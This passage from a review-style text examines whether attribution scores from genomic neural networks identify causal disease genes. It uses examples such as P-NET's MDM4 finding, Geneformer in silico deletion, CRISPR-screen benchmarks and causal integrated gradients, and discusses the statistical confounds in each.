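A disease doesn't change the genetic variants a person inherits, but a network's attributions to those variants still may not be causal. Zhu, Ghose and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*, trained networks to predict eight diseases from genetic variants and scored the variants with DeepLIFT. They caution that the scores are not evidence of causality. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant can predict a disease because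 it lies near one that contributes to it. Similarly, a gene can predict a disease because it is co-expressed with a gene that contributes to it.

### Deleting a gene from a model's input

Masking a gene changes only its value in the data matrix, whereas silencing it in a cell also changes the activity of the genes it controls. In the example where A switches on B, masking A leaves the prediction unchanged, but silencing A in a patient's cells would lower B's activity and reduce the disease. Masking the response gene R changes the prediction, but silencing it would not change the disease.

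Some researchers nevertheless call such edits *in silico perturbation* and use them to look for disease genes. A common tool is Geneformer, a transformer pretrained on single-cell data that reads a cell as a list of genes sorted by expression. To "delete" a gene, the analyst removes it from the list, which moves every gene below it up one place, and then measures how far this shifts the network's internal summary of the cell towards that of a healthy or diseased cell. *Mouse-Geneformer* does this with a disease classifier to identify genes that "contribute significantly to the disease", and *PAH-former* uses the method to pick candidate genes for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

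Deleting a gene can change how Geneformer represents the other genes, so the method goes further than masking one input of a simple perceptron. But a model trained only on untreated cells has learned which genes are expressed together, not the effects of silencing one. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* deletes seven candidate genes for this form of arthritis from Geneformer's input and rightly describes the result as a way to set priorities, "not direct causal proof".

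A more realistic virtual experiment also changes the genes downstream. *Computational inference of cancer-specific vulnerabilities in clinical samples* lowers a target gene's activity, uses a regulatory network to adjust the genes that the target controls, and passes the new profile to a neural network that predicts whether the cell would die. The neural network learned from experiments that measured which genes cancer cell lines need to survive, so its training data include real interventions, but the accuracy of its predictions also depends on whether the regulatory network is correct.

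### MDM4 and other laboratory tests

One of the best-documented laboratory tests of a top-ranked gene comes from the paper that introduced P-NET. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, trained this network to distinguish 333 treatment-resistant tumours from 680 primary ones by their DNA. DeepLIFT ranked known cancer genes such as AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53 highly, along with less expected ones, including MDM4, FGFR1, NOTCH1 and PDGFA. The team chose MDM4 for further study because several high-ranking parts of the network involved TP53, and the MDM4 protein inhibits TP53. They had three kinds of evidence from cells:

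- In an earlier screen, researchers had made prostate cancer cells overproduce 17,255 different gene products and treated the cells with enzalutamide, a drug that blocks androgen signalling. Extra MDM4 made the cells more resistant to the drug.
- Elmarakeby and colleagues disabled MDM4 in four prostate cancer cell lines with the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9. After 12 days, the cells' viability was about 50–80% lower than with control guides that target GFP, a jellyfish gene.
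- A drug that inhibits MDM4 and the related protein MDM2 had a stronger effect on cell lines with normal TP53 than on three lines with mutant TP53.

This is good evidence that some prostate cancer cells need MDM4 to grow, and the difference between cell lines fits the proposed mechanism. It is much weaker evidence that P-NET's ranking identifies such genes in general, because the team did not disable any low-ranked genes for comparison. Cancer cells depend on many genes. If disabling a random gene slowed growth in 10% of cases, a team that tested five random genes would find at least one such gene 41% of the time. The GFP guides are also an imperfect control because they have nothing to cut in ordinary human cells. Cutting DNA can by itself slow the growth of cells with normal TP53, which all four lines have. Guides that cut a gene the cells don't need would be a fairer comparison.

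The experiments also do not show that a neural network was necessary to find MDM4. High amplification of the gene was clearly more common in resistant than in primary tumours, so a simple comparison of frequencies would have flagged it too. The experiments measured growth in a dish, which is not the outcome that P-NET predicts. A 2026 review, *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, still describes MDM4 as a potential treatment target.

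The drug result also suggests that a gene can matter despite a low corrected score. TP53's score fell below zero when Esser-Skala and Fortelny used shuffled labels to correct P-NET's scores, but the gene seems to strongly affect whether blocking MDM4 works in these cell lines.

Few later studies offer a comparable test, since only about 3% of the papers in the survey by Zhou and colleagues had tested an explanation in the laboratory. *PAUSE* scores whole pathways in networks that learn to compress expression data without disease labels, and reports experimental support for its findings in an Alzheimer's dataset. A high score shows that a pathway accounts for much of the variation between samples, but not whether it is involved in the disease, so any evidence of a causal role has to come from the experiment.

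Other studies rely on earlier experiments by other researchers. Ruz Jurado, Rodriguez Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding heart failure subtypes with neural networks via differential explanation analysis*, trained a network to recognise the species, cell type and disease state of heart cells and ranked the genes by Shapley values. LRRK2 is one of their candidates for heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. In support, they cite earlier work in which mice lacking the gene had better heart function than normal mice after surgery to narrow the aorta.

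This is weak support for the ranking. The team looked for evidence after seeing the list, and researchers have studied so many mouse genes that a long list will usually include a few with some effect on the heart. The surgery also resembles a narrowed aortic valve, a different disease class in the same network. Two other candidates, VTI1A and ABCC1, would make a better test because they stood out in the Shapley values of heart muscle cells but not in an ordinary test of differential expression. If silencing them changed the disease, that would suggest attributions can find causes that simpler methods miss. Ruz Jurado and colleagues call for such experiments.

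A fair test would compare top-ranked genes with low-ranked genes of similar expression, and the people measuring the outcome would not know which group each gene was in. Even 20 genes in each group may be too few. If silencing had an effect for 8 of 20 top-ranked genes and 2 of 20 low-ranked ones, the difference would not quite be significant ($p=0.065$ in a two-sided exact test).

### Scoring rankings against CRISPR screens

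CRISPR screens can test thousands of genes at once. CRISPR interference, or CRISPRi, silences a gene without cutting it. In Perturb-seq, each cell receives a guide that silences one gene, and single-cell sequencing shows which guide the cell received and how its other genes responded.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Ihor Kendiukhov uses gene-silencing data to test *attention*, the weights that determine how much a transformer uses one gene when it processes another. Researchers often interpret these weights as a map of which genes regulate which. The data cover about 2,000 silenced genes in more than 640,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line. A second dataset comes from RPE1, a line of retinal cells. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by the attention between them and the silenced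 one, then checked whether the genes whose activity changed ranked highest. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking based on | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in Geneformer | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with the silenced gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| The gene's variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Mean, variance and share of zeros combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
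| The same three plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

An AUROC of 0.7 is weaker evidence than it seems, because ranking genes by variance also predicts which ones respond (third row). That ranking is the same whichever gene the researchers silenced, so it contains no information about regulation. It works because some genes change easily in almost any experiment. The definition of a response may also favor it, because genes counted as changed only if the change was large enough, and variable genes reach such a threshold more easily.

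When Kendiukhov compared each gene that changed with only those unchanged genes that had a similar mean, variance and share of zeros, the AUROC for attention fell to 0.609 in K562 and 0.568 in RPE1. Any claim that a gene ranking predicts the results of a screen needs this kind of comparison. Unlike feature attribution, attention doesn't refer to a particular prediction, so attributions could do better or worse. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the test had no positive control (a method known to recover regulation from such data), so it may be insensitive.

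*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) derives links between genes from the internal circuits of such models and compares 282,250 gene pairs with the K562 screen. The predicted direction of change was right for 56.4% of pairs, and the correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.038. For 36 of 599 source genes, the predicted targets contained significantly more responding genes than expected, but about 30 such results could arise by chance at the 0.05 threshold.

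Even 56.4% may be no better than chance. The paper describes the circuits as dominated by inhibitory links. If predictions and measurements both favour one direction, they will often agree by chance. For example, if 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were in the same direction, unrelated predictions would be right 56% of the time.

The same approach could test a disease or cell-state classifier. *Decoding Heterogenous Single-cell Perturbation Responses* describes a screen of 18,595 genes in a T cell line. It evaluates its methods using genes from another screen, 385 whose silencing impairs T cell activation and 1,297 whose silencing does not. A network like that of Fortelny and Bock, which separates stimulated from unstimulated T cells, could be scored on these 1,682 genes. About 23% of the genes in a random selection from them would be regulators. Even if its attributions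 were perfectly faithful, the network might do no better than this if it relies on genes that respond to activation.

Screens contain errors too. In *Transcriptional and epigenetic regulators of human CD8+ T cell function*, only about half of the guides that a screen had identified affected the same marker, CCR7, in a follow-up with single-cell sequencing. If the other half were false positives, even a ranking that put every true regulator first would have an AUROC of only 0.75. But the guides that showed no effect in the follow-up were present in fewer cells, so some may have real effects that were hard to detect. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attributions on a simulated network, partly because nobody has a complete map of regulation in real cells.

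Results from a cell line also may not apply to patients. For instance, a gene that acts through immune cells may have no effect in a dish that contains only tumour cells. If two genes can replace each other, silencing either one alone may do nothing.

### Attribution with a causal graph

Causal integrated gradients, the method by Michiels and colleagues that gives regulators credit for their effects on other genes, requires a graph of which genes control which. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and linear effects between genes, the score is

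$$\phi_i=w_i\Big(\Delta_i-\sum_{k\to i}b_{ki}\Delta_k\Big)+\sum_{i\to j}w_j\,b_{ij}\,\Delta_i,\qquad \Delta_i=x_i-x'_i,$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the amount by which gene $j$ rises when gene $i$ rises by one unit. The first term is the gene's own contribution, minus the part that its regulators explain. The second is what it contributes through the genes it controls. The analyst supplies the links, and a separate model estimates their strengths from the expression data. The graph must not contain loops, although real genes often regulate each other in loops, so some true links have to go.

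Michiels and colleagues take the links for real cells from OmniPath, a collection of published knowledge about signalling and regulation. To test how errors in the graph affect the method, they changed links among the genes that drive their simulated cells. The table shows how well the method then recovered the driving transcription factors, on a scale from 0 (a random ranking) to 100 (a perfect one). The score with the correct graph was 97.8.

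| Share of links changed | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False links added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Links pointing in the wrong direction do the most damage. Reversing a quarter of the links does more harm than removing half of them. False links do little harm. Michiels and colleagues suggest this is because the genes joined by a false link show no dependence in the data, so the link's estimated strength is close to zero.

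That explanation may not hold in real tissue, where co-expression is widespread. Suppose an unmeasured factor drives genes 1 and 2, which have a correlation of 0.8 but no effect on each other. If the graph wrongly shows gene 1 controlling gene 2, the estimated strength of that link is 0.8. If the neural network uses only gene 2, and both genes are one unit above the baseline, gene 1 scores 0.8 and gene 2 scores 0.2, the same scores they would get if gene 1 did control gene 2. Missing regulators cause errors even when the graph has no false links. When Michiels and colleagues left out one of two regulators in a simulation, the typical error in the credit for indirect effects was about 75% of the size of that credit, compared with 29% when both were included.

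They also tested the method on a classifier of real blood cells, some of them treated with interferon-β, an immune signalling protein. Causal integrated gradients ranked transcription factors that respond to the treatment higher than DeepSHAP and integrated gradients did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. But these factors were identified using SCENIC, a program that infers regulation from expression data and known binding sites, and not by silencing them. The method also moves credit upstream by design, so it will tend to favour transcription factors with many links in the database, whether or not they matter in these cells. The genes that only this method ranked in the top 100 included STAT1, STAT2 and IRF1, which belong to the interferon response, but also JUN, FOS and MYC, which are active in many other processes.

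A simulation provides some evidence that the method does more than reproduce the graph. The method ranked the correct transcription factors highly for all six cell transitions, compared with two for DeepSHAP and none for integrated gradients. However, the simulation used a correct graph. For the interferon data, a comparison with randomly rewired graphs would help show how much of the result comes from the database.

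The shift towards regulators makes the list worse for finding markers. Of its top 100 genes for B cells, 64% differed in expression between treated and untreated cells, compared with 94% of DeepSHAP's.

Researchers can also train the network on the measured effects of changing genes. *Closing the loop* (2025) fine-tunes a single-cell model this way and reports that a larger share of its positive predictions in T cells was then correct. Such data can distinguish gene A from gene R in the first example of this section, because silencing A changes the disease and silencing R does not. But the model still has to be tested on genes that were not silenced in its training data.
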